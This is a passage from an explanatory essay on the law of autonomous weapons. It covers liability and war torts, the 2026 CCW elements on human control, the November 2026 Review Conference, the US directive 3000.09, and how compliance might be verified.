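Any such rule would also have to state what a careful commander does. A 2026 article in The Cove, an Australian Army professional journal, describes a commander with ninety seconds to approve a target that an ally's AI has recommended, and a legal officer with thirty seconds to advise. It finds that published Australian doctrine doesn't yet set the standard for that decision.

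Developers are the natural people to pursue for a software fault, because they can prevent it and a field officer usually can't detect it. But teams write programs with millions of lines of code that no single member fully knows, and Crootof expects that it will be nearly impossible to prove who failed to take due care. Human Rights Watch (2015) concluded that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for fully autonomous weapons. A developer that disclosed the trouble with bulldozers can also fairly tell the driver's family that it didn't decide to use the weapon beside a building site.

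Crootof's own proposal, made in 2016, is the "war tort". A tort is a civil wrong, such as injuring someone in a road accident, for which the law requires compensation instead of punishment. States would be strictly liable for serious violations by their autonomous weapons, meaning they would pay without proof that anyone was at fault. Under a negligence rule, a state that took reasonable care would pay nothing, however many weapons it launched. Under strict liability, each launch adds financial risk, so states have a reason to use the weapons less as well as more carefully.

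In a later article, also called *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) extended the idea to lawful acts and to all weapons. If only some weapons were covered, a state might have to pay for a bulldozer hit by a drone but not for one hit by a shell, and so might choose the shell even where the drone was safer. Crootof's *Implementing War Torts* (2023) considers who could bring claims, where they could bring them, and what defences a state would have.

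| Case | Commander responsible by rule | Developer liable | War torts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer knew of the site | Officer liable, with no dispute about recklessness | Probably not, if it had disclosed the weakness | State pays for a serious violation; under the 2022 version, also if the attack was lawful |
| Officer checked and found none | Officer liable despite taking care, unless the rule requires negligence | Probably not, for the same reason | State pays under the 2022 version |
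| Software ignored the area limit | Officer liable for a fault they couldn't detect, unless the rule requires negligence | Yes, if the family can prove what the law requires | State pays under the 2022 version; under the 2016 version, only if the strike was a serious violation |

War torts would help the driver's family most, but states would have to agree to them. Ronen warns in *Avoid or compensate?* that such a rule would probably disrupt the balance of powers and interests in the law of war, which now leaves civilians to bear incidental losses from lawful attacks. Crootof concedes that states have resisted similar liability for cross-border pollution for decades, but replies that they may object more to being blamed than to paying. The United States paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq, or to their families, between 2001 and early 2007, and a state can make such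 payments without admitting fault.

Compensation also doesn't fully address Sparrow's complaint. He thinks a dead person's relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. The driver's family could receive full payment from a compensation fund without learning either.

### Autonomy or the law?

Most of the responsibility gap in the bulldozer cases comes from the law, which also wouldn't punish a gunner who honestly mistook the contractor's bulldozer for a tank, or a bomber crew whose guided bomb went astray. Heller is right that critics can't count such accidents against autonomous weapons alone. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia is not a clear example of a gap, since operators had reportedly sent it to a petrol station.

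Bo agrees that the gap already exists but not that it is inevitable. Armies can use the word "mistake" to cover failures that run through a whole targeting process. The analyst blames the commander, the commander blames the intelligence, and nobody feels responsible. AI adds more people to this process, including those who label the training pictures. When Bo wrote, no court had heard a war crimes case about an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system, so nobody knew how judges would divide the blame.

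Autonomy can create a gap in responsibility when a machine replaces a person who could have committed a crime. A court can try a soldier who sees a raised white flag and shoots anyway, but if a drone that can't recognise the flag kills the same person, the death may count as an accident. The officer who sent the drone might still be guilty, but only if they knew that people were likely to surrender there and that the drone couldn't recognise a surrender. This will seldom matter for drones that attack radars, but it could matter every time someone tries to surrender to a drone that hunts soldiers.

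## What states require of human control

The officer who checked the ground and still killed a bulldozer driver probably broke no rule. The law of war sets no maximum search area for an autonomous weapon, no time limit and no list of things it may look for. Governments have discussed such limits in Geneva for more than a decade. On the night of 4 September 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed on "the basic elements" for defining these weapons and their use, according to the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026).

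The elements are not binding, and a later instrument may change them. They matter because governments that disagree as much as Russia's and Austria's accepted them. The United States also has its own rules, which bind its armed forces.

### Which weapons the elements cover

Before the adoption, the chair explained for the record how the group understood its definition, according to a United Nations transcript. This understanding draws the line in much the same place as the American directive. The definition excludes a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves selected a specific group of targets, but includes it if they have selected only a class of targets. It therefore does not cover a small drone that follows a marked lorry after losing its link.

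One draft would have excluded a weapon from the autonomous category only if people had chosen both the specific target and the moment of engagement. According to a UN transcript, one delegation objected that once people have chosen the specific target, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human". Under the timing condition, a last-mile drone might have counted as autonomous because its software times the final dive.

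The chair also recorded that the definition depends on what a system is capable of, not on its purpose or main function. This is hard to reconcile with the exclusion for specific groups, because an LRASM that a crew sends against one flotilla may still be capable of searching the sea for any warship.

### The requirements and the weapons they would affect

Most of the requirements were already in the December 2025 rolling text of the GGE on LAWS. The July 2026 draft added others, and delegations weakened or removed several in the final week.

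| Requirement | Closest view of control | Effect on present weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may use a weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires | The ICRC's, and Wood's stricter standard | Depends on the use: a Harpy may pass over a desert and fail near a town |
| Users limit the types of target, the duration and the area | Wood's operational constraints and targeting parameters | Rules out no type of weapon, because the text contains no figures |
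| Users restrict the weapon to military objects (gone by July 2026) | The ICRC's | Would have ruled out the Molniya trained to find propane tanks, and arguably drones that hunt people |
| The weapon is adequately predictable, reliable and traceable | The ICRC's | Easy for a Harpy, harder for anything that relies on a neural network |
| A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations | Devitt's view of command | Rules out no weapon, only launches that nobody assessed |
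| The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without a human | Wood's, against Hepworth and colleagues | No fielded weapon is publicly known to do this |
| People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it destroys or disables itself | Supervision on the loop, or a limit set beforehand | The Harpy and Brimstone pass if their self-destruction works |

These requirements allow a weapon to select its own targets within limits. None of them includes the rule Roff and Moyes wanted, under which a person would decide on each attack.

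Those limits can be very wide. A Harpy's user could comply by writing "200 square kilometres, nine hours" into the plan, provided they could anticipate what the drone would do there. The December draft also listed the number of engagements as something to limit, but the chair's proposals in the last week omitted it. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. Without a cap, one officer's approval can cover as many strikes as the weapons can carry out, whereas a cap of one strike requires a separate launch for each.

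Dropping the limit on targets probably changed more. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed limiting targets to objectives that are military by nature and banning weapons that target people. The July draft contained neither measure. Campaigners were still asking for the ban the day before the adoption. Without the ban, an army could argue that drones like the ten at Chasiv Yar are acceptable if it confines them to a trench and gives them a time limit.

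Beskrestnov described a Russian drone that explodes wherever jamming disturbs it. Because the explosion also destroys the drone, it could satisfy the clause on deactivation and still kill the people living below. Only the requirements about the weapon's effects and about civilians would forbid the strike.

Turkey stated for the record that the clause on mission parameters allows a weapon to act within parameters a human has authorised, including to navigate and protect itself. On that reading, the robot ambulance could have chosen its own route around the fallen tree if its orders had allowed detours, but the drone that finds a radar two kilometres outside its search box could not attack it, even if the strike would serve the commander's intent.

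### Predictable but not explainable

The July draft required weapons to be explainable as well as predictable, reliable and traceable. The chair's revision of 3 September dropped "explainable". A speaker from Nottingham University proposed definitions that make the difference clear, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript:

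- Traceability is recording and keeping a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that someone can reconstruct them.
- Reliability is the probability that it functions correctly.
- Predictability is being able to anticipate its behaviour under foreseeable conditions.
- Explainability is being able to understand its inputs, outputs and behaviour under those conditions.

Suppose a weapon has attacked a combine harvester. Its log shows the image and a score of 0.91 for "tank", so the decision is traceable. Tests show that the weapon makes this mistake with one combine in fifty, so engineers know roughly how reliable it is. They may still not know which feature of the image misled the network. Under the July draft, that missing explanation would have been a problem for every weapon that uses a neural network to choose its targets. The September revision lets an army rely on test results instead.

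Chile and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots objected to the deletion. The word "adequately" is also imprecise. According to a United Nations transcript, Singapore observed in another session that several delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability the text required. The elements set no acceptable error rate, so states can't use them to decide whether a weapon that mistakes 2 per cent of farm vehicles for tanks is reliable enough.

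### Does control have to last?

Canada and Panama called the clauses on human control the heart of the discussion. One proposed edit would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that the requirement would contradict the idea of autonomy and could not work in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, too fast for a human to intervene meaningfully. The exchange appears in the United Nations transcript of an earlier session that week.

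Israel supported the change from "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment" for a similar reason. It feared readers would take the older phrase to mean ongoing control of a weapon in action. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operational limits, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it. Wood's officer does most of these things before launching the anti-tank weapon. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs, and that the judgement the law calls for must stay human.

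The ICRC accepted that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but said that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. So the ICRC, Israel and Wood all think that a weapon nobody can recall may be lawful. They disagree about how tight the limits must be and whether people may ever be the target.

Bangladesh worried that a phrase allowing humans to exercise control "directly or indirectly" might reduce human involvement to something remote or procedural. It wanted the human determination to rest on the circumstances of the actual attack. The phrase seems to allow an officer to sign a standing order in January for drones that fly in June, since that is a form of indirect control.

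### A minimum or a menu

Delegations also disagreed about whether an army has to apply all of the measures. Canada did not regard them as existing obligations, or as obligations that must all be met together, because it thought the right measures depend on the context. The ICRC insisted that every autonomous weapon needs all of them, though the details will vary. It pointed out that two of the measures require only that users be able to limit or deactivate a weapon, not that they do so.

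The revision of 3 September added the words "as feasible" to the paragraph on factors to consider when exercising judgement. Sri Lanka objected that this turns a legal duty into "a discretionary operational preference". In an area full of jammers, for instance, an army could argue that supervision was never feasible and use weapons that nobody could supervise. But the law of war already requires attackers to take precautions as far as feasible, so the addition may have weakened the text less than Sri Lanka feared.

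The chair also removed a paragraph from the December draft under which states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning's session, the chair told delegates that some of them thought "shall" sounded too much like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties they already had. Germany joined the consensus but recorded that it considers these issues an integral part of any future negotiations. Armenia and India were concerned about diversion, in which a weapon sold to one user ends up with another. A rule that covers only use does not apply until someone launches the weapon, and a militia may have bought large numbers of them by then.

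### The Review Conference of November 2026

In November the parties had to decide what to do with the elements. On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, had asked for a strict mandate to negotiate (Bot Mutiny, *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons*, 2026, summarising a report in The Guardian). Under that mandate, an expert group would have met for 25 days in 2027 and submitted a draft protocol the same year. Britain did not join the request.

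Counts of the treaty's supporters vary because they measure different things. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) cites Stop Killer Robots' count of 130 countries that support a binding instrument and about a dozen that oppose one. Jurist reports that by the middle of the conference, the same campaign counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. In October, 163 states had voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. That committee decides by majority, but the CCW does not, so the vote could not produce a CCW mandate.

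The main governments took these positions:

- The United States preferred voluntary norms, and wanted individual states to impose their own controls in line with existing law.
- Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance, but wanted each state to choose the form. It also wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.
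- China had said in September that it supported the continued development of rules within the convention and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone. This committed it neither to a treaty nor against one.
- European states were divided about the mandate. Austria, Belgium and Ireland belonged to a group of seven that led the push for a binding protocol. Britain wanted a new mandate with broad support that preserved the September consensus.

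The statements by Russia, China and Britain come from a transcript of the September preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria warned at the same meeting that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not resolve anything.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft mandate changed over the last two days. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the operative words were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, though nobody seemed to know what that was, and overnight it was weakened to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions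 and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

Løvold favours a treaty and blames both Russia and the United States. The account of the last night supports the charge against Russia better, because the decisive objections it describes came from Russia. The United States contributed earlier, when both countries were weakening the text clause by clause.

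The conference ended on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument by consensus. States will decide only after it is drafted whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

This is a small advance, though the Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called it a "significant step forward". The previous mandate was for elements of an instrument and the new one is for an instrument itself, but any state can still stop it from becoming law. The treaty's supporters could negotiate outside this forum, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. An autonomous weapons treaty made the same way could set a standard and restrain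 its members' exports, but it would not bind Russia, whose army uses the V2U.

### The American directive

The Pentagon's 2023 directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". It regulates autonomous weapons mainly through testing and approval of the systems. It does not require a person to approve each target, and it sets no limit on the area or time in which a weapon may operate.

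Testers have to show that a weapon functions as expected in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. An inflatable decoy tank would therefore be a fair test of the anti-tank weapon in D-14. After a change to the software, testers have to retest the weapon's safety features.

A new autonomous weapon also needs senior approval twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it before formal development, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the armed forces field it, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the one for research, and all three officials must approve again. The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this review:

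- semi-autonomous weapons, such as a missile fired at a target that a person picked;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or crewed ships and vehicles, from sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment and not people;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft, on the same condition;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a jammer does.

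The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. Phalanx is exempt because it defends a ship, and a last-mile drone is exempt because it counts as semi-autonomous. An American version of Harpy would need both approvals, which the reviewers could grant. The directive bans no weapon outright, so in practice "appropriate" means whatever these officials and the commanders under them accept.

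The presidential memorandum of June 2026 allowed 90 days for revising the directive. That period ended on 3 September, while the experts in Geneva were still arguing over their text. By early December the Pentagon had not published a revised directive, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so members of Congress may learn of a revision before the public does.

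The directive governs which weapons the Pentagon develops and fields, while targeting doctrine guides the staff who choose what to strike. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 on a revision of that doctrine in which AI might initiate actions under human control. How much control that leaves depends on what "initiate" means. An officer is in the loop if the software opens a file on a possible target and the officer decides whether to strike, but only on the loop if the software starts a strike that the officer can cancel. The Reaper in Trabucco's scenario also acted under human control in this loose sense, because its operator could have refused during the first fourteen seconds.

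### Is existing law enough?

*US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already bind the people who launch an attack, whatever weapon they use. Even without a new treaty, these rules forbid an officer from launching a drone if the officer has no idea what it will hit.

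New prohibitions could also forbid weapons that would spare civilians. Russia says autonomous weapons have big advantages in this respect. Wood's example of the command centre illustrates this better, since the armed quadcopter kills fewer cleaners than the guided bomb. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would forbid the quadcopter but still allow the commander to use the bomb.

Those who want new rules reply that the existing ones require a result without specifying how to reach it. Suppose one officer sends a Harpy to search a desert valley for an hour, and another sends one to search a province for nine hours. Both can claim to have taken feasible precautions. Lawyers could argue for years about whether the second search was lawful, but a two-hour limit would settle the question. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary, and far too strict over an empty ocean, so negotiators would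 need to set different limits for different surroundings.

States also have different obligations under existing law. Turkey joined the September consensus on the understanding that each "must" in the text applies only to the extent of a state's own obligations. It noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains the detailed rules on precautions and on reviewing new weapons. The United States is not a party either. Much of that treaty reflects customary law that binds all states, but states disagree about how much. Austria fears "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", and a protocol would at least give its parties one text.

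In Geneva, Russia wanted to restore a sentence under which the law applies regardless of the technology used. The United States objected because some rules, such as those on mines and incendiary weapons, do depend on the technology. States wrote those rules even though general principles already covered both kinds of weapon. They could also write specific rules for weapons that select their own targets, so the American objection helps states that want such rules, perhaps more than the United States intended.

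The ICRC adds that police forces might acquire weapons built to attack people in war. Human rights law allows the police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a weapon that fires at whoever matches a profile could hardly meet that standard. The law of war does not apply to ordinary police operations, so this concern remains even if that law is adequate for armies.

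Existing law is enough for the worst cases. It already prohibits sending a drone to blow up propane tanks at a petrol station in a city, unless the attackers had some military reason that nobody has yet made public. It is much less useful for deciding how much killing a person may authorise with one launch, the question on which Wood and the campaigners disagree.

### Checking whether anyone complies

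An arms inspector can count missiles, but can't tell by looking at an Altius whether it will wait for an operator's approval. The December draft does not provide for international inspection. It asks states to review their own weapons and investigate their own incidents, and any exchange of information about the reviews is voluntary. Turkey also stated for the record that nothing in the final report should require anyone to share source code or training data.

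If existing law remains the only standard, outsiders will mostly have to judge compliance from strikes that have gone wrong. Wreckage can reveal a lot, as it did in Zaporizhzhia, but a careful army would encrypt its drones' memory, and drones that work well leave less wreckage to examine.

A rule with definite limits would be easier to check, because an army could prove afterwards what it had set:

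1. Before launch, the staff record the class of target, the area, the time limit and the responsible officer in a file.
2. A computer turns the file into a hash, a short string of characters that would come out differently if anyone altered the file.
3. The army sends the hash to a neutral body, which cannot read the plan from it.
4. If someone disputes a strike, the army hands over the file. The neutral body computes the hash again, and a match shows that nobody has changed the file since the launch.

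This would show, for example, that an officer had excluded the building site, but not that the drone stayed out of it. Investigators would need a log sent before the drone exploded, and a drone without a communications link can't send one. The army would also have to register every launch, because otherwise it could register only the ones it was happy to defend. It would also have to show its plans to an outsider, which armies are rarely willing to do.

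The same method could be used to check compliance with a rule that a human must approve each attack, with a sealed record of who approved which target and when. The record would prove that an officer pressed the button at a given time. A series of approvals 20 seconds apart would also suggest to investigators that the officer had reviewed little information before each one.
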